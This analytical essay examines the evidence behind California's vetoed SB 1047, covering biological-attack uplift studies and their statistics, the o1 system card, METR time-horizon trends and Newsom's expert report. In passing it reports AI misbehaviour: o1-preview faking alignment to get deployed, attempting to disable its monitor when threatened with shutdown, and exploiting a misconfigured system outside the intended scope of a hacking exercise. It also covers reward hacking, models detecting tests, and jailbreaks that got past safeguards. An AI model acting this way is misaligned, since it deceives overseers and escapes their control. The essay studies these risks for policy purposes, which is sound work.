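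Mouton and colleagues worked at RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government. They had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers. Each team received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe or a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

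Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational grades using a geometric mean, so that a plan with strong operations but unworkable biology would still score badly. Plans written with a language model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the 3.52 average for plans written without one, but this difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). None of the twelve plans was good enough to guide an effective attack.

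Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help someone plan a biological attack. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because, by their own account, one of the models refused many detailed questions, which sent its teams back to searching the web. The result for that model reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge, and someone who got around the safeguards might have done better.

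The make-up of the teams also seemed to matter more than the models did. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or AI produced some of the worst plans even though they had a model. Another, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's restrictions, got the highest score, 5.24. But only four experts graded that plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team also succeeded in biology mostly by diligently reading scientific papers.

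The other study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly chose 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the other 25 had the internet alone. The biologists with GPT-4 got a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

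Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

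Both studies tested what people could write down, and neither asked anyone to grow, prepare or release anything. OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. It also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. A model adds less if the information is already available, but the rarity of attacks suggests that something else is stopping them, most likely the laboratory work.

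### What can 25 people per group show?

Whether a result that is "not statistically significant" can be read as "no effect" depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. A critic of SB 1047 could have read either study's result as "no effect".

Researchers measure effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores are spread. If GPT-4 raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, the average person with GPT-4 would do better than about 79 percent of the people without it. Statisticians usually want a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With *n* people per group, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

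(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. For *n* = 25 this gives 0.79, or 0.81 with a small correction. The chance of detecting a smaller effect falls quickly:

| True effect (standard deviations) | Chance that a study with 25 per group detects it | People per group needed for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 64 |
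| 0.8 | 79% | 26 |

If a model gave people an advantage of half a standard deviation, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

OpenAI's actual test checked only for improvements, which makes them somewhat easier to detect, but it also corrected for the number of comparisons. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant. If it corrected for all 50 combinations, the required level was 0.1 percent, and only an effect of more than 1.1 standard deviations would have had a good chance of meeting it.

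That correction is good practice when the main worry is announcing a discovery that isn't real. For a safety test, missing a danger may be the worse mistake, as OpenAI argued. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. This is a good reason to run a larger study, but it doesn't prove that the gain was real, because the correction is meant to prevent researchers from choosing the most favorable test after seeing the results.

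The RAND study was much less sensitive because it compared teams, four without a model and eight with one. It could reliably detect only an effect of nearly two standard deviations or more. A 95 percent confidence interval for the models' effect, calculated from the published scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore consistent with models that hindered attackers, did nothing, or helped them by almost a point on a nine-point scale.

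An effect too small for either study to detect reliably could still matter a great deal among the few people who are close to being able to write a workable plan. As an invented example, suppose that ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that only people at least three standard deviations above the average can write such a plan. That is about one person in 740. If a model raised everyone's ability by half a standard deviation, the share would rise to about one in 160, more than four times as many. The shift might make no difference, however, if everyone who wrote a workable plan then failed in the laboratory.

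The two experiments could rule out a dramatic effect of the tested models on written plans, but not a smaller one. They provide no good evidence that any effect was dangerous.

### The warning signs in September 2024

SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI (2024) published its safety test results in a "system card" dated 12 September. On a scale of low, medium, high and critical risk, it rated both models medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. OpenAI's own rules allowed it to release only models rated medium or lower.

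The biological rating was medium because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered this a limited risk, since such experts already know a lot, but wrote that the ability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". It judged that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because creating them takes hands-on laboratory skill.

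Some of the tests behind the rating showed clear improvement. Biologists compared the models' answers with answers that human experts had written using the internet. They judged a version of o1-preview without its final safety training to be more accurate than the experts 72 percent of the time, against about 52 percent for the older GPT-4o. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, that version scored 75 percent and GPT-4o scored 57 percent. Other tests showed little or no progress. o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o on questions about cloning DNA, and the models mostly failed at practical steps on a computer, such as ordering DNA.

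The rating's weak point is its claim about non-experts. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory test when it released o1-preview. OpenAI may well have been right about beginners, but it relied on general knowledge of how hard laboratory work is. Nobody had measured whether a beginner with the model could do that work.

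Two outside organizations also tested the models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers, gave o1-preview a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes. In some runs it behaved as the developers wanted only so that they would release it. Apollo thought o1-preview was capable of simple scheming but not the kind that leads to catastrophe, though its tests could not definitively rule that out. METR, a nonprofit that tests for dangerous capabilities, had access to the final o1-preview for less than a week. It found that the models were no better at autonomous tasks than the best public model, but couldn't confidently say how capable they might be with more work.

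The system card also describes a hacking exercise in which the computer that o1-preview was supposed to attack failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. The incident caused no harm, and OpenAI called the behavior benign. In conventional exercises, the models were mediocre hackers that solved none of the university-level challenges and were far from being able to shut down a power grid.

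### How likely was a catastrophe?

Governments had already asked scientists for a joint assessment. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, reviewed the research for a summit in Seoul that May. According to the summary in Digital Scholarship's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, they found that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly by many measures, but researchers disagreed about whether there had been much progress on basic problems such as reasoning about cause and effect. Experts expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress and had only a limited understanding of how the systems worked.

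A legislator who wanted scientific agreement before acting would have found that scientists agreed mostly on how little anyone knew. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the interim report, was willing to act anyway. In August, he and three other professors wrote to Newsom that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain, but that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests and other precautions. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge within years. Their letter contains no new data to support this, so it counts as expert judgment. But it is consistent with the interim report, because a person can be unsure when something will happen and still think it likely enough to prepare for.

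Whether a biological attack succeeds also depends on motives, materials and laboratory work, but the research of 2024 dealt almost entirely with the help that a model could give. In early 2024 it found that this help had a small and uncertain effect on written tasks, and in September it found that newer models were clearly better. The evidence on the other factors was the long record of failed or feeble attacks, which gives some reason for optimism. Nobody could have used all this to estimate the probability of a successful attack with much confidence.

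The evidence of likely harm was thus real but weak. It supported the claims that AI models were beginning to help experts with parts of a dangerous task and that this help was improving. It didn't show that a catastrophe was probable, or that a model above the bill's threshold would be the one to enable it. The evidence for the other critical harms was weaker still. By September, it was an overstatement to call the danger purely hypothetical, as some critics did. Wiener also overstated the evidence when he called the danger "well-documented", unless he meant only that many well-informed people had written about it.

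### Would the bill's duties have worked?

Lofgren's complaint about missing tests was strongest here. The o1 system card shows that a company could do something like the assessment the bill required, using a mixture of exams, expert comparisons and outside testers, but that much was left to judgment. OpenAI had admitted in January that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so even with a precise result, a developer would not know whether to release a model.

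There was a little evidence about safeguards. In the RAND study, refusals frustrated the teams using one of the models, but a team using the other reported that it could "easily get around" the restrictions. OpenAI used an automated method to rephrase forbidden requests until a model answered them. o1-preview resisted 44 percent of the time and o1-mini only 15 percent. Safeguards evidently made misuse harder without preventing it. The bill required reasonable care, not perfect safeguards, but these results don't show how much harm the required precautions would have averted.

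No one knew whether the bill covered the right models, either. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in the European Union's AI Act. The passage didn't mention the bill's threshold, but the bill used the same 10^26 operations as the executive order. A law aimed at the most capable models needs some threshold, and training compute is at least easy to measure, but the threshold is still a guess about where danger begins.

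Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the bill would have "minimal effect" on people who wanted to build such weapons. If California discouraged a company from publishing a model, Californians could download a similar one published in another state. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the bill applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever it was based, and few companies that can spend $100 million on a model would give up that market. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Their argument for these controls is stronger. If laboratory work is what stops most attackers, controls on materials and equipment might prevent more attacks than rules for AI developers. But a state can have both, and Lofgren and Eshoo offered no measurements of how well physical controls work either.

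Supporters relied mostly on analogy. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that aircraft and medicines had become remarkably safe through deliberate effort by industry and government. This suggests that regulation can work in general, but those regulators could learn from crashes and clinical trials.

The concept of marginal risk can also be applied to the law, by asking how much safety it would have added to what companies were already doing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill as undemanding, partly because the developers already claimed to carry out such assessments. No independent auditor had checked that claim as of 2024. If it was true, the law would have changed little at those companies beyond adding audits, penalties and whistleblower protection, but it could have changed a lot if the claim was false or if the companies stopped the assessments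 under commercial pressure.

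## What would an empirical trajectory analysis be?

When Newsom faulted SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis," the term did not refer to an established method. To be useful to lawmakers, such a study would have to measure successive AI systems on one scale, work out how fast they are improving, and estimate how capable they will be by the time a law takes effect. METR, the nonprofit that had tested o1-preview, published a study of roughly this kind in March 2025, six months after the veto.

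### Finding a common scale

In 2024 researchers knew a lot about what went into AI models. Two of them had calculated in 2018 that the computing used for AI training was doubling about every 3.4 months. Researchers had more trouble measuring how much the models were improving. They mostly relied on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but models were mastering new benchmarks faster and faster. Nobody can say how a score of 90 percent on an easy old benchmark compares with 20 percent on a hard new one.

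*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A task that takes an hour counts as a one-hour task, whether the model attempting it dates from 2019 or 2025.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score all of them.

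The researchers then timed professionals, who averaged about five years of experience, on most of the tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Next, the models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Every model worked through a "scaffold", software that lets it run programs, read the results and try again.

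### Reading off the horizon

Models fail more often on longer tasks, and their success rate falls fairly steadily with the logarithm of the length. On a logarithmic scale, going from ten minutes to twenty is the same step as going from one hour to two. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. The results determine β, which describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the model's "50 percent time horizon". When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

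Success half the time is a low standard for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50 percent. If it is five times shorter, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds 80 percent of the time on 24-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, 20 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks. If the same curve held at the extremes, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 35 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

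A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

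### From horizons to a trajectory

One horizon describes one model. To get a trajectory, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew the best straight line through the points. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Here *t* is the time since the starting date, *h0* is the horizon on that date, and *d* is the horizon's doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

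Small differences in *d* soon become large differences in the forecast. Over the 24 months after the veto, a doubling time of seven months would multiply task length by 2^(24/7), or about 11, while a doubling time of four months would multiply it by 2^6, or 64. If a model could manage ten-minute tasks at the start, its successor could manage tasks of just under two hours in the slower case and more than ten hours in the faster one.

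Both of those doubling times are realistic. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170 and got a different answer for each starting year:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Implied growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 290 times |

An analyst could honestly report the top row to calm a legislature or the bottom row to alarm it. The bottom row is the most recent but also the least secure, because it relies on the fewest models. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old task set, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days.

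### How fast did the horizon actually grow?

Measurements since the veto favor the faster estimates. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew about 144-fold in 21 months, doubling about every three months. Under the seven-month doubling trend it would have grown 8-fold over the same period, and under a four-month trend 38-fold.

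GPT-4o may be too weak a starting point, because stronger models had come out by the time of the veto. But even if the best model in September 2024 had a horizon of 20 minutes, the horizon doubled about every three months from then until Opus 4.6.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take it literally. But even the bottom of that range would mean 64-fold growth since GPT-4o. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

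Part of this speed may come from the scale itself. The method assumes that each doubling of a task's length is about equally hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. GPT-4o's horizon was in that easy stretch, so its successors could lengthen their horizons quickly at first without a proportionate improvement in ability. But this can't explain the later growth from 30 minutes to 12 hours, which took place on the harder part of the scale.

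Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also provides independent evidence of a change of pace. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of capability and describes a clear acceleration in several of them, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, 17 days before the veto.

### What the official reports add

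A time horizon for software tasks is an indirect measure of the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. It is relevant to cyberattacks and to models that act with little oversight, but METR's tasks don't include making a pathogen. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, is broader. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology.

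AISI also tested developers' safeguards by looking for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways of getting around a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, or roughly 40-fold, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

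The trends report is probably the closest thing to what Newsom described. It is empirical and covers several years and most of the dangers the bill addressed. But by design it makes no policy recommendations, so a legislature with a report like this would still have to decide how much danger justifies a law.

The International AI Safety Report, the successor to the interim report that Bengio chaired in 2024, reviews other people's research instead of running its own tests. That gives it a wider view, but a review always comes out after the studies it covers, and a yearly schedule proved too slow. In 2025 its writers published an update between editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, their article in Transformer, explains why. SB 1047, which in effect required one trajectory analysis a year, might have had the same problem.

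### When models outgrow the tests

Researchers need some tasks that a model fails in order to measure its horizon, and by 2026 METR was running out of them. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

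Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the work, is also most successful on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

METR could write longer tasks, but they are expensive to test on people. A single attempt at a one-month task costs a month of an expert's salary, and the expert may fail. By the time METR has enough timings, the next models may be able to do the task. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

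That update included longer tasks and some that require judgment. Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

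Several other comparisons suggest that horizons overstate what models can do at work:

- Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR's horizons are based on people who are new to a project, so a "one-hour task" may take an insider only a few minutes.
- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.
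- The writer Ramez Naam looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolated METR horizons, at 80 percent success, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

These objections are serious for the absolute numbers but less so for the trend, because if every horizon is ten times too long, the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the assumptions about the human timings. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error in the timings shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam, however, argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. If he is right, the measured growth rate is also higher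 than the rate for the work companies need done.

### Prompting, and models that recognize a test

A test result describes a model together with its instructions and tools. When METR moved to new testing software in 2026, GPT-4o's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were sensitive to the scaffold. The effect is small next to a 144-fold increase, but it could matter to a developer whose model is just below a legal limit. Someone may always find a better way to use a model after testing ends.

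A newer problem is that models may recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI says its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognizes a test may give the answers its evaluators want and act differently with real users. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

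This is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of ability. A model can behave well while someone is watching and badly otherwise, but it can't fake the ability to solve a hard programming problem unless the scoring is flawed. So, cheating aside, a success is good evidence that a model has an ability. A failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have failed on purpose or been prompted poorly. Legislators therefore have more reason to doubt a reassuring result than an alarming one.

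### Why a capability trend is not a probability of harm

Suppose that a trajectory analysis covered biology and was perfectly accurate. It still wouldn't yield the probability of an attack, which also depends on motives, safeguards, laboratory work and the chance of being caught. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Say that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. One in ten gets useful instructions, one in a hundred of those succeeds in the laboratory, and half of those who succeed escape detection. The expected number of attacks per year is

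100 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05

or one every 20 years. If a better model gives useful instructions to four in ten people, the expected number rises to 0.2, or one every five years. But if developers also improve their safeguards so that only one person in ten gets the instructions, the number goes back to 0.05. And if the laboratory work is practically impossible for these people, the expected number is close to zero however good the instructions are.

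A capability trend bears mainly on the second of these four numbers, and perhaps on the third if models become good at guiding people through laboratory work. It doesn't measure how many people want to try, and police work and controls on materials can change without any change in AI. AISI's jailbreak results show that defenses have also improved, so a study that tracked only capability would have overstated the danger.

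Developers have had to act without knowing most of these numbers. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because of the information the models could provide about dangerous weapons. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous, as a Transformer article by the International AI Safety Report's writers noted.

### What a legislator could have learned in September 2024

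Nobody had completed a time-horizon study when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but California could have commissioned one while the legislature was debating the bill. The older models or close substitutes were still available, and the statistics are simple. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 2,529 hours of human work would have cost about $250,000, and the staff to design and run the tests would have added a good deal more.

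We can estimate what it would have found. METR's original measurements put GPT-2's horizon at two seconds in February 2019 and GPT-4o's at about nine minutes in May 2024. A line through those two points gives a doubling time of just under eight months. An analyst who extended that line to February 2026 would have predicted a horizon of about one hour, but METR measured about twelve hours. A careful analyst would have included a wide margin of error, but probably not one wide enough to cover a factor of twelve.

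The direction of progress was therefore predictable but its speed was not, and the pace has not settled since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of this acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research, a kind of feedback that a formula with a constant doubling time leaves out.

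Even the slow forecast would have been useful in 2024. The RAND experiment, which found no measurable help for attackers, used models from the summer of 2023, and the bill's first audits would have taken place in 2026. With a doubling time of seven months, horizons would grow about 20-fold between those dates. A legislator who knew this would have had good reason not to treat the experiment as a guide to the models the law would govern. The same forecast would have supported the bill's annual revision of its thresholds and shown the weakness of a fixed $100 million minimum.

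An empirical trajectory analysis would not have settled how to vote on SB 1047, because it would not have estimated the likelihood of a mass-casualty attack or tested the bill's remedies.

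## What did the governor's expert group deliver?

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the kind of study he had found missing. His office announced that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, with a focus on "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models". Nearly nine months later, the group published the California Report. It contains policy principles and a broad definition of evidence, but no trajectory analysis of its own.

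### The commission

Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of the computing college at Berkeley. Li had argued against SB 1047 in Fortune that August. Five days before the veto, Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had called for a "high evidentiary standard" behind highly committal policy in an article on which he was first author. But the two dozen reviewers of the draft included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported the bill in a letter to state leaders.

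Bommasani and colleagues published a draft of their report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. They describe their task more loosely than the governor's office had, saying that Newsom wanted a report to help California with the "deployment, use, and governance" of generative AI, including guardrails against material risks. Their description doesn't mention a trajectory analysis. People who commented on the draft were often unsure what the group's job was.

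By June the governor's staff were also describing the work differently. In their press release for the final version, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025), they repeated the wording of the original commission but called the result "a policy framework for workable guardrails". They wrote that it rested on an "empirical, science-based analysis" of AI's capabilities and risks, omitting the earlier word "trajectory".

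### What is in the California Report?

The group offers eight principles, most of them general. It says lawmakers should balance AI's benefits against its risks, use many kinds of evidence, and build safety into early decisions. They should also make developers disclose more, protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and collect reports of harm after a model's release. The thresholds that decide which companies a law covers should fit the law's purpose. The group supports this advice with historical cases from the internet, tobacco and energy industries.

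Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any bill. They mention SB 1047 only in passing, as an attempt to make safety practices visible and as an example of a monetary threshold. They leave out the threshold of 10^26 operations that was also in the bill's final text. Readers would have to work out from the principles whether Newsom was right that the bill lacked evidence.

The group based its account of what AI could do largely on the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, the January 2025 edition of the review that Bengio chairs. Ninety-six experts contributed to it. According to the California Report's summary, most experts agreed that models could help with small and medium programming tasks and solve textbook problems up to graduate level, but could not carry out long projects on their own, such as several days of programming.

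This snapshot quickly went out of date. Eight months after the report's final version, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

Experts still disagreed about how fast AI would advance, the group reports, and there was some evidence for each view. It also repeats an estimate that the computing used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Even that one number allows a simple forecast. If training compute quadruples every year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

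ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years

or about 20 months. So if the leading models had just reached the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, their successors would reach SB 1047's 10^26 in less than two years. Bommasani and colleagues made no calculation of this kind. They tested no models and fitted no trend, although METR had published its method in the same month as their draft. They did add a short survey of findings since the veto, but the forecasts in it are the AI companies' own.

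### Does evidence have to mean observed harm?

The group's main answer to the veto message is about what counts as evidence. Newsom had left it unclear whether a harm must occur before the state may regulate it. Bommasani and colleagues reject that requirement and count "theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning" as evidence, along with data on past harms. For example, they say nobody needs to "observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

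The example shows that people can sometimes know about a harm in advance, which refutes the view that only past harm counts. It is less helpful as a comparison with AI. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had a well-tested theory of fission, yet their bets on its power before the July 1945 test ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. They knew what kind of harm to expect but not how much. AI researchers have no comparable theory for converting a model's score on a biology test into an expected number of deaths. The group itself calls the scientific foundations of modern AI immature.

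In place of such a theory, it recommends historical comparison, modeling and simulation, and adversarial testing. One example of adversarial testing is an experiment in which researchers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal. The model tried to deactivate the mechanism monitoring it in 5 percent of cases. The group doubts that results like this show an immediate danger, but treats them as a warning that later models may be hard to control. That seems reasonable, because the experiment shows that the behavior is possible, but its frequency in a staged situation is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

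The group wants simulations for a different reason. Testing models one at a time can't show the combined effect of millions of people using them, just as measuring one car's exhaust can't show what all cars together do to the climate. This is a good argument for simulating AI use on a large scale, but the group didn't attempt such a simulation.

It also distinguishes the safety of a knife from the safety of a knife on a playground, because danger depends on the setting as well as the tool. This partly excuses the missing trajectory analysis, since a trend in AI capabilities describes only the tool. But lawmakers who have to plan for the settings where AI is used would still want to know how capable it will be in two years.

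### The case for acting early

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the chance to regulate AI well may pass. Early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse because later systems and habits build on them. Safety is therefore easiest to add at the beginning, during what political scientists call a policy window. The group writes that if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, the stakes of inaction at this moment are "extremely high".

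This conclusion depends on whether those people are right, and the group says it is uncertain about that. It also says that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. Some think the dangers are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months. A legislature can't use this to make a decision without some view of its own about how likely the extreme risks are.

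The claim that early decisions are hard to reverse also applies to laws. A badly designed rule from 2024 might have shaped the industry for decades, just as a badly designed network protocol might. The group proposes flexible rules, with thresholds that the state can update or replace. That reduces the problem, although legislatures don't always revisit laws they have passed.

A lawmaker can make more use of the group's sorting of risks by the state of the evidence, which again follows the international review. There was already clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. The evidence was unclear but growing for AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, loss of human control, and large effects on jobs. The main harms SB 1047 addressed belong to this less certain category.

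Newsom had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones at Dreamforce. The group's label, "unclear but growing", is better than "hypothetical" because it allows for change. The group ties the growth in evidence to the growth in capabilities, so a lawmaker who finds the evidence too weak one year has a reason to look again the next. But the label gives no threshold at which the evidence becomes strong enough for a law.

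For the uncertain risks, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning any risk AI models create beyond the levels "society is accustomed to from prior technologies", such as search engines. SB 1047's definition of critical harm already did something similar. The group's wording is looser than the usual definition, because people can become accustomed to a serious risk and may disagree about whether they have. The group also does not say how large a marginal risk would justify a law.

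### Criticism of the draft

More than 60 people and organizations commented on the March draft. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the comments. For brevity, Bommasani and colleagues leave out the praise and summarize the criticism. They don't name the critics, so a reader can't tell whether an objection to, say, mandatory disclosure came from a professor or from a company that would have to disclose.

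In their comments, some critics were confused about how evidence-based policy could work when developers hold most of the information and governments and the public have little. This is a problem for Newsom's demand for evidence, because a state that waits for companies to provide it gives them some control over when the state can act. To address this, the group proposes requiring more disclosure and incident reporting.

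Other critics thought the historical cases were unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models, unlike the tobacco and oil companies of the past. The final version has a disclaimer that the group doesn't mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Some also complained that the cases mostly showed policies that had succeeded. This matters because historical comparison is one of the group's main kinds of evidence, and leaving out failed regulations makes regulation look more effective than it is.

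The critics who raised compute thresholds all agreed that they had serious flaws, but some considered them necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. A few people doubted that California had the expertise to oversee AI at all.

In response, the group added recent evidence about the risks of frontier models and strengthened its warning against relying on training compute alone. It also acknowledged that companies might challenge disclosure rules on First Amendment free speech grounds. The group did not list a clearer definition of evidence, or a standard for how much is enough, among its changes. It writes that it disagrees with many of the criticisms it reports.

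### Would SB 1047 have passed the test?

Under the group's definition, SB 1047 had evidence behind it in September 2024. OpenAI's safety tests of o1-preview included adversarial testing, and the RAND and OpenAI experiments on biological attacks measured marginal risk directly. Even the comparison with aircraft and medicines in Bengio and his colleagues' letter counts as historical evidence, although they didn't develop it. The trade associations' complaint that the harms were "entirely theoretical" would not be enough to dismiss the bill, because theory can also count as evidence.

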